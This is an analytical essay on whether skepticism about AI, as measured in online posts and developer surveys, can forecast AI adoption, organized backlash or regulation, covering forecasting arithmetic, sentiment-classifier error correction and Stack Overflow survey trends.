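# Public skepticism about AI as a signal for forecasting adoption and regulation

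## What the signal is and what it would have to predict

Public skepticism about artificial intelligence appears in programmers' forums, on social media and in opinion polls. People doubt that AI tools work as advertised, or they fear what the technology will do to jobs, safety and public life. Companies, investors and governments could use these complaints to make forecasts if they tend to come before a slowdown in use, an opposition movement or a new law. Whether they do is an empirical question. Falling trust does not always mean falling use. In Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), a summary of its survey of more than 49,000 developers, the share using AI tools had risen to 80% while the share trusting their accuracy had fallen from 40% to 29%.

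Skepticism discourse is public statements, online or in surveys, expressing doubt about AI's usefulness, reliability, safety or social value. Some of it comes from practitioners, people who build, use or study a technology for work, such as developers, physicians and computer scientists. They often encounter a tool's failures before anyone else, which is the main reason to think their complaints might be an early signal.

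Researchers can measure sentiment, stance, volume and salience in public discussion of AI. Sentiment is the positive or negative tone of a text, whatever its subject. Stance is support for, or opposition to, a named target such as a product or a bill. A developer who complains that a coding assistant has broken the build again, but says that working without it is now unthinkable, expresses negative sentiment and a favorable stance. A resident who is delighted that the county rejected a data center (a building full of the computers that run AI) expresses positive sentiment while opposing the project. Volume is the number of posts, which goes up when a platform gains users as well as when people get angrier. Salience is how much attention people give an issue, regardless of which side they take, so it can rise sharply while opinion stays the same.

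The outcomes being forecast also need careful definitions. Adoption is the measured use of AI by people or firms, including whether they use it, how often and for what. One measure is the share of American companies that use AI to produce goods and services, which the US Census Bureau put at 5.1% in an estimate cited in *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (The Economist, 2024). Backlash is organized opposition that harms its target, for example through protests, boycotts, blocked projects or lost elections. A reasonable measure would be the number of data-center projects that local opponents stop in a given quarter. A regulatory move is a binding government act, meaning a law, rule, order, ban or moratorium. Bills that die in committee and senators' speeches do not qualify. One measure is the number of states that enact a restriction in a year.

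These outcomes need not move together. A county can halt construction of a data center in the same month that its residents use chatbots more than ever. The claim that skepticism predicts trouble for AI is therefore too vague to test, because "trouble" could mean any of these outcomes.

### Hits, false alarms and base rates

Signals like public skepticism easily look predictive in hindsight. Someone who searches the archives for the months before a restriction passed will almost certainly find angry posts. The same search would also find them in places where no restriction passed, but few people run it there.

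A real forecast has to meet stricter requirements. The forecaster must state a lead time, the interval between the signal's appearance and the outcome, because a prediction that something will happen "eventually" can never be proven wrong. The forecaster must also give a base rate, which is how often the outcome happens in comparable situations regardless of the signal, and count false alarms as well as hits. A false alarm is a case in which the signal appeared but the outcome did not follow within the stated time. Finally, the forecast must be more accurate than a simple baseline that ignores the signal, such as "about as many as last year".

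An invented example shows how these fit together. Suppose that 10% of US states enact a restriction on AI in a given year, and that complaints surge in the six months before 60% of the enactments and in 20% of the states that enact nothing. With 50 states, the counts are as follows.

| | Enacts a restriction | Enacts nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surge of complaint | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| No surge | 2 | 36 | 38 |
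| Total | 5 | 45 | 50 |

The likelihood ratio is how much more often the signal appears before the outcome than when no outcome follows. Here it is 60% divided by 20%, or 3. To apply it, a forecaster turns the base rate into odds and multiplies:

odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by 3 gives odds of 3 to 9, which is 3 chances in 12, or 25%. The top row of the table shows the same result, since 3 of the 12 states with a surge enacted a law. The other 9 surges were false alarms, even though most of the new laws did follow a surge in complaints. The absence of a surge is also informative, since only 2 of the 38 states without one enacted a law, about 5%.

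The signal's value depends heavily on the base rate. A likelihood ratio of 3 raises a 50% chance to 75%, but a 1% chance to only about 3%. Rare events such as a national moratorium therefore stay unlikely even after a fairly good warning.

The gain over the baseline can also look smaller than the likelihood ratio suggests. A common way to score probability forecasts is to square the gap between each forecast and what happened (1 if the state acted, 0 if not) and average over all the states, so lower is better. A forecaster who says 10% for every state scores 0.090. One who uses the signal, and says 25% for the twelve states with a surge and 5% for the rest, scores 0.083, which is only about 8% better even though a surge triples the odds that a state acts.

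A flat 10% is also an easy baseline to beat, because a forecaster who follows state politics already knows which legislatures have a bill close to a vote. If people are posting because of the bill, adding the posts to the forecast counts the same news twice. The relevant likelihood ratio is among states that look alike on everything the forecaster knew beforehand, and it is likely to be smaller than 3.

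### Why complaint might come first

This arithmetic doesn't explain why complaints would predict anything. Social scientists and market analysts have offered several reasons, but they disagree about what complaints should predict.

The economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* describes two ways a customer or member can respond on noticing that an organization has got worse. They can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or try to change things by complaining, which he called voice. Voice includes letters to the management, appeals to a higher authority and public protests. Loyalty makes people less likely to leave, which gives voice more time to work. As a result, many of the people complaining about a product are still using it, which complicates forecasting.

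Good evidence links declining quality to voice. In *Exit, Tweets, and Loyalty*, Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2021) studied 4 million tweets to or about US airlines and found that voice increased when quality deteriorated, with a larger effect for airlines that operated a large share of the flights in a market. They model voice as part of an unwritten bargain, in which customers bother to complain because the firm has reason to respond. Complaint is therefore a decent indicator that something has gone wrong, but not of what customers will do next. Commenting on an earlier version of the study, Miller (2016) pointed out that it treats voice as the outcome, with performance and market power as the causes, and asked whether voice is a substitute for exit, which is the question that matters for forecasting adoption.

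Hirschman's framework gives no single prediction about adoption, because the outcome depends on how hard it is to leave. If switching is easy, disappointed users may leave, and use can fall with little complaint. If switching is hard, perhaps because an employer has built the tool into the job, complaints can accumulate while use holds steady or grows. The developers of 2025 fit that second pattern, though this alone does not show that pressure from employers explains it. The framework suggests more about regulation, because people who cannot leave have a reason to appeal to the government. Homeowners near a data center, for example, cannot opt out of it the way a dissatisfied customer can cancel a chatbot subscription. If this reasoning is right, complaints should better predict government action on uses of AI that people cannot opt out of.

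Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, described an "issue-attention cycle" in American politics, in which public attention to a problem rises and then fades. At first, a bad condition exists for some time, but only experts and interest groups worry about it. Then dramatic events alarm the public, who are also very confident that someone can fix the problem quickly. Slowly people learn what a fix would require, and that the problem comes partly from arrangements that benefit millions of them. Some get discouraged, some feel threatened and avoid thinking about the subject, and others get bored. Another issue then takes over, and the old one gets little attention apart from occasional revivals.

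Downs held that public attention follows the cycle more than it follows real conditions, which are usually worse before the public notices than afterwards. The level of complaint is therefore weak evidence of whether harm has increased or anyone has solved the problem. Downs had no theory of adoption, but his account implies that complaint could rise and fall with hardly any change in what people use. It also implies that new regulation is most likely while attention is high, because political pressure is strongest then. The agencies and programs that governments create in that period almost always outlive it. Downs's example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, set up early in the War on Poverty, which still existed after poverty had faded as a central issue.

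Downs thought only some problems go through the cycle. These tend to hurt a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and not be intrinsically exciting. Noise from a data center seems to fit this description. Job losses would not fit if most workers expected to lose their own jobs, and Downs gives no particular reason to expect interest in such a problem to wane.

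Downs argued from impressions. More than a decade later, Peters and Hogwood (1985) brought data to the question in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, coding 2,071 creations, replacements and abolitions of US federal organizations between 1933 and 1982. They measured salience with 79 Gallup polls that asked Americans to name the country's most important problem. Organizational activity peaked in the same decade as public concern in seven of twelve policy areas, in the following decade in four, and in the preceding decade in one, social welfare. Activity also stayed higher after a peak than it had been before, by 66% on average in the areas where they made the comparison, which supports Downs's view that institutions persist. The match in timing was weaker when they counted only entirely new organizations, whose creation peaked in the same decade as public concern in five areas, in the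 following decade in four, and in the preceding decade in three.

That is some support for the idea that government follows attention, but it is a long way from a usable forecast. A decade is far too coarse a unit, as Peters and Hogwood acknowledged; "same decade" could mean that the agency came first and the public concern eight years later. One of the four "decade after" results is also doubtful. By their own counts, activity in commerce peaked in the 1930s, but the polls began only in 1935, so the data cannot show public concern peaking a decade earlier. A deeper limitation is that the design could not detect false alarms, in which the public became alarmed and government did nothing. Every series of numbers has a highest point, so each policy area was bound to have one peak of concern and one peak of activity to match up.

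The account best known in the technology industry comes from Gartner, a research and advisory firm. *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (Linden and Fenn, 2003) presented the hype cycle as a model to help companies decide when to adopt a new technology. The model plots expectations over time. Expectations climb to a peak after a breakthrough or a product launch gets people talking, then fall into a "trough of disillusionment", in which, by Gartner's description, the excitement wears off and early adopters report performance problems and low returns. Expectations then recover along a "slope of enlightenment" and settle on a "plateau of productivity".

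If the curve is taken at face value, disillusionment is a stage on the way to wide adoption, so a wave of bad reviews would be a reason to expect more use later rather than less. The model can't predict regulation because it doesn't include legislatures. BigDATAwire (2025) reported that Gartner had placed generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and code, in the trough that year, and that only 43% of organizations considered their data ready for AI. Developers' use rose that same year, so use can evidently grow while expectations are in the trough. Gartner (2026) described AI investment as strong and the value that companies got from it as uneven.

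The main empirical objection is that many technologies do not follow the curve. The Economist extended a 2016 analysis by the investor Michael Mullany, using Gartner's placements of dozens of technologies over the years, and estimated that perhaps a fifth go all the way from innovation through excitement and despondency to widespread adoption. Cloud computing grew in more or less a straight line. Web3 and carbon nanotubes drew excitement, then faded and have not meaningfully recovered. Of the technologies that fell into the trough, six in ten did not rise again. That base rate makes recovery somewhat less likely than not, so "it's only the trough" is a poor answer to a critic.

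Those numbers are weak evidence because they depend on where Gartner's analysts decide to place each technology. Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania told the magazine that "vibe-based data" of this kind can settle very little. The reasoning is also partly circular, because reports of disappointment help define the trough, so many complaints are to be expected there. And a base rate for technologies in general can mislead about a particular one. The same article cited a drop in AI use among American firms, from 5.4% to 5.1%, as a reason to doubt AI's future, but a year later use was still rising among the developers who answered Stack Overflow's survey.

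## How sentiment in posts is measured, and what studies of AI discussion have found

Gartner's analysts place a technology on the hype cycle by judgment, while researchers who study online posts collect thousands of posts about AI, label each one positive, negative or neutral, and track the shares over time. The resulting percentages depend on which posts the researchers collected, what they counted as negative, and how often their labeling software was wrong, so they are not necessarily more reliable than an analyst's judgment.

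### From posts to a percentage

Where researchers look for posts and what they search for tilt the result. A product's subreddit (a Reddit forum on one subject) is full of its users, for example, while a search for an insult mostly finds critics. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) uses posts from 20 subreddits about AI companies and their products. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) uses posts from three programming subreddits and the technology site Hacker News that contain the exact phrase "AI slop", a derisive name for low-quality AI output. *Public sentiments on the fourth industrial revolution* (Abbonato, 2024) covers tweets about AI, robotics and other new technologies in six European countries. Abbonato started from the Twitter accounts of the best-selling newspapers and translated the keywords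 into each language.

Keyword searches also return posts that have nothing to do with AI. Rumriankit, Monden and colleagues (2026), in *How Developers Discuss Generative AI*, searched the public issue tracker of Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, where people report bugs and request features. One of their search terms was "Cursor", which can mean an AI coding tool or the marker on a screen. They left "GPT" out of the initial search to avoid false matches. The search returned 43,806 issues, but in a sample of 300 that they read, 44.7% mentioned an AI term only incidentally. They then trained a filter on hand-labeled issues, which kept 25,227 of the results.

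Next, people write labeling rules, label a few hundred posts by hand, and leave the rest to software. The labelers don't fully agree with each other. In Meakpaiboonwattana, Tarntong and colleagues' *Social Media Reactions to Open Source Promotions* (2025), a study of Hacker News, two researchers labeled the same posts separately and reached a kappa of 0.72 for stories and 0.63 for comments. (A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.) They settled their differences by discussion, which gives the software a single answer to match but doesn't make the hard cases any clearer.

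The researchers then compare the software's labels with the human ones, using a few standard measures. Sensitivity, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of truly negative posts that the software labels negative. Specificity is the share of the other posts that it does not label negative. Precision is the share of its negative labels that are correct. Many papers report only an F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, where higher is better.

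Finally, researchers add up the labels by week or month, using either counts or shares. Counts rise when there is more to discuss. In the Visual Studio Code tracker, issues matching the AI keywords rose from 3,168 in 2024 to 20,278 in 2025, as Microsoft built AI chat and agents into the editor. This sixfold rise is weak evidence that users had become angrier. Shares can also mislead, because growth in one subject lowers the percentages for all the others. Rumriankit and colleagues tracked 122 topics and found 17 in significant decline, including terminals and keyboard shortcuts. When they repeated the analysis on the filtered issues, no topic declined, so they treated the apparent declines as side effects of AI's growth.

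Sentiment measured from old posts can also differ from what a forecaster would have measured at the time, because some posts have since been deleted. Rahimzadeh and colleagues began with 849,603 posts and dropped about 181,000, roughly a fifth, that users or moderators had deleted. This is a reasonable way to clean a dataset, but a forecaster working in real time would have seen some of those posts.

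### Word lists, trained classifiers and language models

The oldest method is the word list. SentiStrength, a tool widely used by software researchers, has 298 positive and 465 negative terms, each with a strength, and adds up the scores of the words it finds. This is fast and easy to inspect, but it ignores how words combine, so a developer who advises against a library "even though it is robust and fast" gets a positive score. Technical vocabulary also causes errors. Programmers use words like "commit" and "patch" without expressing any feeling, and a message thanking someone for fixing a memory leak can contain several negative-sounding words.

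A trained classifier learns from labeled examples instead. Researchers usually build modern classifiers by fine-tuning a general language model such as RoBERTa, which means training it further on posts that people have labeled. The classifier can learn that "not recommend" outweighs "robust" when a post contains both. It also learns patterns specific to its training text, so one trained only on film reviews may do badly on bug reports.

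Stance detection requires both a post and a target, the thing the opinion is about. A sentiment tool can't properly score "Thank goodness the governor vetoed that awful AI bill" because it isn't given a target. For forecasting regulation, the relevant target is the bill. In the studies of AI discussion described below, Rahimzadeh and colleagues scored sentiment toward the AI model that a post named, and Meakpaiboonwattana and colleagues scored whether a post was for or against AI. These measures are close to stance toward a product or a technology, but they don't measure stance toward a law.

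The newest approach is to describe the labels to a large language model in ordinary words and ask it to choose one for each post. Researchers call this zero-shot labeling if the instructions contain no labeled examples. It works for sentiment or stance, since the instructions can name a target. Researchers don't have to label thousands of training posts, but they still need some hand-labeled posts to measure how often the model is wrong.

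The older tools performed poorly on developers' writing. In *Sentiment Analysis for Software Engineering*, Lin, Zampetti and colleagues (2018) describe an earlier comparison of four popular general-purpose tools. The tools disagreed with human labels and with one another, with no pair reaching a kappa above 0.25. They disagreed so much that the choice of tool could reverse a study's conclusion.

Lin and colleagues wanted to recommend software libraries by mining opinions from Stack Overflow, the programmers' question-and-answer site. They spent about 90 hours labeling 1,500 sentences and their parts to retrain one sentiment analysis tool. It still did badly, so they abandoned the plan and tested five tools on the same sentences.

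| Tool | Sentences labeled correctly, of 1,500 | Negative sentences found (sensitivity) | Negative labels that were right (precision) | Sentences labeled negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentiStrength (word list) | 1,043 | 43% | 40% | 13% |
| NLTK (word list and rules) | 1,168 | 8% | 63% | 2% |
| Stanford CoreNLP (neural network, film reviews) | 604 | 84% | 18% | 56% |
| SentiStrength-SE (adapted for software) | 1,170 | 19% | 50% | 4% |
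| Stanford CoreNLP retrained on Stack Overflow | 1,139 | 37% | 37% | 12% |

The last column is calculated from the published scores. The paper is inconsistent about whether 178 sentences were negative and 131 positive or the reverse, but its scores add up only if people labeled 178 negative, which is about 12%. On the same sentences, one tool would have labeled 2% negative and another 56%. People labeled 1,191 of the sentences neutral, so a program that labeled every sentence neutral would have beaten all five tools.

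Some of the same tools did much better on app reviews and on comments from Jira, another issue tracker. But the Jira test was easier because it contained no neutral sentences, which make up most of what developers write.

*Assessment of Off-the-Shelf SE-specific Sentiment Analysis Tools* (2020) repeated two earlier studies, one of security discussions on the code-sharing site GitHub and one of how people write questions on Stack Overflow, using only tools built for software engineering ("SE"). Even these tools could lead to contradictory results at a fine-grained level. The paper suggests that each platform may need its own tuning, since jargon and conventions differ from site to site. This would make it harder to combine Reddit, Hacker News and GitHub in a single index.

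Language models have improved sentiment analysis. *Revisiting Sentiment Analysis for Software Engineering* (Zhang, Irsan and colleagues, 2023) compared large language models with smaller fine-tuned ones on developers' text. The large models did better when labeled examples were scarce or unbalanced, and the small ones when they were plentiful and balanced. *Sentiment analysis for software engineering* (Alfayez and Binkhonain, 2026) tested zero-shot methods on seven sets of developer text, from code reviews to app reviews, and found that the best of them matched fine-tuned models. On Hacker News posts about AI, Meakpaiboonwattana and colleagues got an F1 score of 0.76 from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, for both stories and comments. The best of three fine-tuned models scored 0.73 for stories and 0.71 for comments.

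These scores come from models that are no longer close to the best available. Alfayez and Binkhonain chose their generative model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, in May 2024, and today's models would probably make fewer mistakes. But better models may not remove the main causes of error they found. One was subjectivity, where human labelers could reasonably have chosen a different label. The other was polar facts, which are plain statements of good or bad news with no emotion in them, such as "The assistant deleted my test files." Whether that sentence counts as negative or neutral depends on the labeling rules, and much of what practitioners write about AI tools is similar.

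### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

Errors in labeling individual posts would matter less if they canceled out in the total. In general they don't, but if the error rates are known, a researcher can correct for them. The posts that a classifier labels negative include the truly negative ones that it catches and the others that it labels wrongly:

observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

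Solving for the true share gives

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a classifier has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.80, and labels 40% of posts negative. The true share of negative posts is (0.40 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.80 − 1), or 0.20 / 0.65, which is about 31%. In a batch of 1,000 posts, about 308 would be truly negative, and the classifier would correctly label 262 of them. It would also wrongly label 138 of the other 692 as negative, for a total of 400.

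By the same formula, when the true share rises by 10 points, the observed share rises by 10 × 0.65, or 6.5 points. A forecaster watching for sudden jumps would therefore see each one shrunk by about a third. The random week-to-week noise would remain, making small but real shifts harder to detect.

A classifier can get the overall share of negative text right and still be almost useless for detecting change. The retrained tool in Lin and colleagues' test labeled 12% of sentences negative, matching the human figure, but only because its errors roughly canceled out. It missed nearly two-thirds of the negative sentences and wrongly labeled about as many others negative. Its sensitivity was 0.365 and its specificity works out at about 0.91, so a true rise of 10 points would have appeared as a rise of less than 3.

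The correction assumes that the classifier's error rates stay the same, but they can shift as language changes. If specificity in the first example fell from 0.80 to 0.75 because people had started using new slang, the observed share would rise from 40% to about 43% with no change in opinion. A rise in sarcasm could lower the observed share, because a classifier that takes mock enthusiasm literally would miss more complaints. Baltes and colleagues marked 155 of their 978 coded posts about AI slop as sarcastic.

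The error rates are also only estimates. Rahimzadeh and colleagues checked their classifier against 150 hand-labeled posts, where it had an F1 score of 0.82. If 38% of such a sample were negative, about 93 posts would remain for estimating specificity, and if the measured specificity were 0.80, the true value could easily be anywhere from 0.72 to 0.88. With those limits, the formula gives a true share between 21% and 38% for an observed share of 40%. The hand-labeled sample can therefore be a larger source of uncertainty than the hundreds of thousands of posts the classifier labels.

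An F1 score alone is not enough to make the correction, because many combinations of sensitivity and specificity produce the same score. Precision can't replace specificity, because it depends on how common the target posts are, but a reader who knows that share can convert one into the other. Rumriankit and colleagues report a precision of 0.79 and a recall of 0.84 for their relevance filter. If 55% of the issues it was tested on were truly about AI, as in the sample they read by hand, those figures imply a specificity of about 0.72. The filter kept 57.6% of issues, and the formula corrects this to 53%, close to the 55% they found by hand.

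The same logic applies to three labels, but it requires the full table of which labels the software confuses with which. If most mistakes are between negative and neutral, as is likely with polar facts, the balance of positive to negative posts can be far off even when the software almost never mistakes positive posts for negative ones.

### How negative the discussion is

Two large studies found more negative posts than positive ones. Appiah and Htait's *AI in the Public Eye* (2025) used a fine-tuned RoBERTa model to classify 133,004 posts from Twitter, YouTube and Reddit between 2017 and 2024, and rated 46% negative, 39% neutral and 15% positive. Rahimzadeh and colleagues collected 668,063 Reddit posts from October 2022 to December 2025 and used a language model to score those that mentioned only one AI model. Of the scored posts, 38% were rated negative, 42% neutral and 20% positive.

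The gap between 46% and 38% may mean very little. If the classifier behind the lower figure had a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.80, one with the same sensitivity but a specificity of 0.69 would produce 46% from the same posts. The two studies also differ in platforms, years and labeling rules, so the difference is not good evidence of a trend.

On Hacker News, by contrast, Meakpaiboonwattana and colleagues found that most posts were neutral and that more were positive than negative. Their sample covered 2,195 stories and 4,476 comments from May 2022 to May 2024, and positive comments outnumbered negative ones throughout. Their sampling method explains much of this. They collected only stories that linked to a GitHub project and had an AI term in the title. Many of these were announcements, and contributors to the projects had posted at least 19% of them. The researchers counted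 only direct replies, and people who reply to a stranger's free tool probably like trying tools. They would likely have found a different mood if they had searched the same site for layoffs or copyright.

Baltes and colleagues searched for complaints about AI, so almost all the posts they collected were complaints. In September 2025 they gathered 1,154 posts from 12 Reddit threads and three pages of Hacker News results, dropping a thirteenth Reddit thread because it was about using AI successfully. They acknowledge that their search left out neutral and positive accounts. They wanted to find out what the complaints were about, and they make no claim about how common each one is among developers. An AI model assigned the codes, then one of the researchers checked every code and changed 234 of them, which is far more checking than most such studies do.

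The most common theme, found in 256 of the 978 posts that received a code, was the incentives that produce slop, such as bosses who want speed and metrics that reward quantity. The next most common were the limitations of the tools (227 posts) and ways to keep slop under control (226). Reviewers objected that AI had moved work onto them, and one team reported 30 sets of proposed code changes a day for six reviewers. Others described managers pushing AI tools on their teams. These people are complaining about tools they aren't free to drop, which is Hirschman's "voice" without "exit", so their complaints are poor evidence that use is about to fall.

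Some of the posts point to changes in behavior. Developers described teams that refuse to review more than 500 lines at a time, or that require authors to check their own AI-written code first. Baltes and colleagues also note that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for bug reports after AI-generated ones wasted their time. An adoption measure that records only whether a firm uses AI would miss these limits on how people use it, which are set by the people who have to review what it produces.

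Where people post affects what they complain about as well as their tone. Among the issues that Rumriankit and colleagues read after filtering, 49% were about fixing bugs and 21% about productivity and workflow. Only 2.4% concerned hallucination, where AI models produce plausible falsehoods, and 0.6% concerned licensing. People use an issue tracker to get something fixed, and Microsoft can't resolve problems with copyright law there. The study measured topics rather than sentiment, so it doesn't show whether users were becoming more or less satisfied. But it shows that a concern could be widespread elsewhere and still be absent from a tracker.

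An earlier study found that sentiment on Reddit varied by topic. In *Excitements and Concerns in the Post-ChatGPT Era*, Qi, Pan and colleagues (2023) collected 33,912 comments from 388 subreddits in the half year after ChatGPT's release and labeled them using GPT-3.5, with an F1 score of 0.7. Positive comments outnumbered negative ones in discussions of gaming and prompt writing, while negative comments led in discussions of job automation and of OpenAI and the AI industry. The overall share of negative comments can therefore rise without anyone changing their mind, if people who used to post about prompts start posting about jobs. Such a rise might still help forecast regulation, since attention has moved to a subject that legislators care about, but it could easily mislead a forecast of adoption.

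Wang and Ge (2026), in *Are Economists Open to AI?*, analyzed 1.26 million posts from 2012 to 2024 on Economics Job Market Rumors, an anonymous forum for economists known for gossip and abuse. They used 53,585 published papers to define research topics, including AI, and measured how close in meaning each post was to each topic, rather than searching for keywords. A language model then scored every post from 0 to 1 for openness, curiosity, negative tone and "poisonousness". Posts closer to the AI topic were less open, less curious and more negative, but somewhat less poisonous.

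The association is weak. In Wang and Ge's linear model, a post one standard deviation closer to the AI topic scores about 0.012 lower on openness, while scores vary by about 0.22 from post to post. Their variables together explain less than half a percent of the variation. Discussion of AI on the forum became less open and more negative in the early years, started to improve around 2018, and was relatively favorable from 2022 onward. The recovery began well before ChatGPT and continued in years when Reddit posts about OpenAI were becoming more negative. Wang and Ge warn that the forum does not represent economists as a whole, but even a single forum's record illustrates that practitioners' attitudes can move in opposite directions in different fields.

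### Product releases and short swings

Sentiment in Reddit posts about different AI companies also moved in opposite directions. Rahimzadeh and colleagues used the same classifier for all the posts and found that the negative share of those about OpenAI's models rose from 27% in late 2022 to 46% in late 2025. For Anthropic's models, the negative share fell from 49% in late 2023 to 27% in late 2025, and the positive share rose from about 20% to 35%. A single index of AI sentiment on Reddit would mostly reflect sentiment about OpenAI, because about two-thirds of the posts were about its models.

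On top of these trends came jumps around product launches. The researchers compared equal periods before and after each release, with these results for some of the largest shifts:

| Release | Change in positive share (points) | Change in negative share (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 (Anthropic) | +5.3 | −10.5 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | −3.5 | +10.3 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | +4.2 | +8.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) | −8.1 | +16.0 |

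If their classifier shrinks changes as much as the one in the worked example, the true swings were about 50% larger than measured. Either way, a forecaster who treated sentiment in the weeks after GPT-5's release as public opinion about AI would have measured the reception of one product. Some swings were also short, such as the shift after Google's Gemini 2.5, which lasted only several weeks. The comparison periods for Google averaged 104 days, so the method probably understates how sharp the first reaction was.

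The content of the complaints makes them even harder to use. After the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that rivaled OpenAI's at a low price, the number of Reddit posts about it rose from 119 to 2,253, and much of the anger was about error messages and downtime that kept people from using it. The largest surge of negative sentiment in the dataset was therefore a sign that adoption had outpaced capacity. The backlash against GPT-5 also came from attached users, but they were upset because OpenAI had replaced an older model, GPT-4o, that some of them relied on for work and others treated as a companion. Sentiment partly recovered with GPT-5.1, mainly because complaints about GPT-5 declined.

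Claude 4 is a useful comparison because the improvement in mood came with a visible change in what people were doing. Anthropic made its coding tool, Claude Code, generally available at the same time. In samples of 100 posts each, mentions of Claude Code rose from 13 before the release to 64 after it, but the samples came from the themes that were shrinking and growing, so they overstate the change across all posts. Posts about using a product for a specific job are closer to adoption than praise or anger, so they might be a better signal, but Rahimzadeh and colleagues did not compare them with usage figures. They also caution that Reddit's AI communities lean toward early adopters and that AI may have written some of the posts.

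### Whether any of the studies tested a forecast

None of these studies reports testing whether posts predicted a later change in the use of AI, an organized backlash or a binding rule. Rahimzadeh and colleagues examine whether releases changed sentiment, whereas a forecaster needs to know what sentiment predicts. Wang and Ge describe only associations and trends. Rumriankit and colleagues test whether topics rise or fall over time, and Baltes and colleagues describe the discourse at a single moment. The abstract of Appiah and Htait's paper reports shares, topics and a surge in discussion from 2022, but no prediction. Without data on outcomes, a forecaster can't count hits and false alarms or calculate a likelihood ratio.

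Meakpaiboonwattana and colleagues tracked GitHub activity on AI projects that people had discussed on Hacker News. For 163 projects that had existed for at least six months, they compared the month before the Hacker News post with the month after and found significant increases in contributors, in copies that other programmers made to work on, and in stars, GitHub's version of a bookmark. They also grouped projects by the tone of the comments and followed them for five months. Projects with positive comments generally had higher average growth in code changes than those with neutral or negative comments.

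This is only weak evidence that tone comes before activity. The researchers reported a significance test for the effect of appearing on Hacker News, but not for the difference between well-liked and disliked projects. Good projects attract both kind comments and contributors, so the comments may have added nothing to what a knowledgeable programmer could learn from the code. To find out, the researchers would have had to predict each project's growth from its earlier activity, then check on new projects whether adding the tone of the comments improved the prediction. Even then, the result would apply only to individual open-source projects. A project can fail because its users have moved to a better AI tool, so real disappointment in its comments can coincide with rising AI adoption.

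## Surveys of developers and the public

Surveys also reach people who never post about AI, and repeating a question every year can show whether opinion has changed. But the answers depend on the wording, the choices offered and who gets the question. Changes in these could account for much of the apparent movement in trust in the best-known survey of developers.

### Developers' use and opinion of AI

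Stack Overflow has asked about AI in its annual survey since 2023. The figures below come from Stack Overflow's *Hype or not?* (2023), *2024 Developer Survey* (2024), *Developer Survey 2025* (2025) and *Developer Survey 2026* (2026).

| Year | Use AI tools | View them favorably | Trust their accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 44% | 77% | 42% |
| 2024 | 62% | 72% | 43% |
| 2025 | 79% | 60% | 33% |
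| 2026 | Question changed | 62% | Question changed |

The 2026 survey has no figure for AI use that is directly comparable with the earlier ones. Stack Overflow used to ask about AI in the "development process", but in 2026 it asked respondents to tick each kind of AI tool or agent they used in their role at work (Our World in Data, *Share of professional software developers using AI tools*, 2026). Agents are AI programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. The 2026 results page reports that 80% of respondents used AI for at least an hour a day. That percentage probably covers only daily users, because Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) gives the top category (four or more hours) of what appears to be the same data as a share of daily users.

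Other evidence suggests that use kept growing. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share of respondents using agents rose from 31% in the 2025 survey to 59% in a smaller survey in April 2026. A chart comparing the two surveys in Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) seems to pair the 2025 figures with the wrong 2026 answers. Its text description puts the share using neither agents nor any other AI tools at 14% in 2025 and 21% in 2026, which would suggest a decline in use, but the 2025 question about agents did not offer that answer. Among professional developers that year, 14% used AI only in "copilot/autocomplete mode" and 37% had no plans to use agents.

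Developers' stated plans predicted their use of AI tools better than favorability did. Favorability fell in 2024, but use rose by another 17 points the next year. In 2023, 44% used AI tools and another 26% planned to start soon, which suggested 70% for 2024. The actual figure was 62%. In 2024, users and planners made up 76%, and a year later 79% were using the tools. Forecasts based on these totals would have missed by 8 points and then by 3, compared with 18 and 17 for a forecast of no change. Two comparisons are weak evidence, though, and for 2025, repeating the previous year's rise would have given 80%, which is closer still.

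### Who answered the questions

The fall in favorability and trust between Stack Overflow's 2024 and 2025 surveys is less certain than it looks, because different groups seem to have answered the questions each year. In 2024, 60,907 people answered the question about use, and about 37,600 of them used AI tools. The question about trust got 37,302 answers, so Stack Overflow evidently asked only users. In 2025, 33,662 people answered the question about use and 33,244 answered the one about trust, so non-users must have answered both.

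In 2025, 32.7% of all respondents trusted AI's accuracy, and 78.5% used AI. If no non-users trusted it, about 42% of users did (32.7 / 78.5), almost the same as the 43% in 2024. If non-users trusted it as much as users did, trust among users fell by about 10 points, from 43% to 32.7%. The true fall was probably somewhere in between.

The same problem affects favorability. The number of people who answered that question in 2024 matches the number using or planning to use AI tools, while in 2025 nearly everyone answered. If nobody in the 16% with no plans to use AI viewed it favorably, favorability among the rest would be 71% in 2025, compared with 72% in 2024. The rise in unfavorable views from 6% to 20% could also come largely from people who had never wanted the tools and whom Stack Overflow had not asked before.

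A question about how well AI tools handle complex tasks allows a rough check. The 2025 version added an answer for people who didn't use AI for such tasks or didn't know how well it handled them. Excluding those respondents, 36% rated the tools good or very good in both years, while the share rating them bad or very poor rose from 43% to 48%. This suggests that opinion did worsen modestly among people with experience of the tools. The check is rough because the exclusion also removes some users.

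Opinion seems to have become slightly more divided between 2025 and 2026. Favorable views rose by about two points, and unfavorable views rose by about one point to 21.5%. The share choosing "very favorable" rose from 23% to 32%, but the next answer down had changed from "favorable" to "somewhat favorable", which may have led some satisfied users to choose "very favorable" instead.

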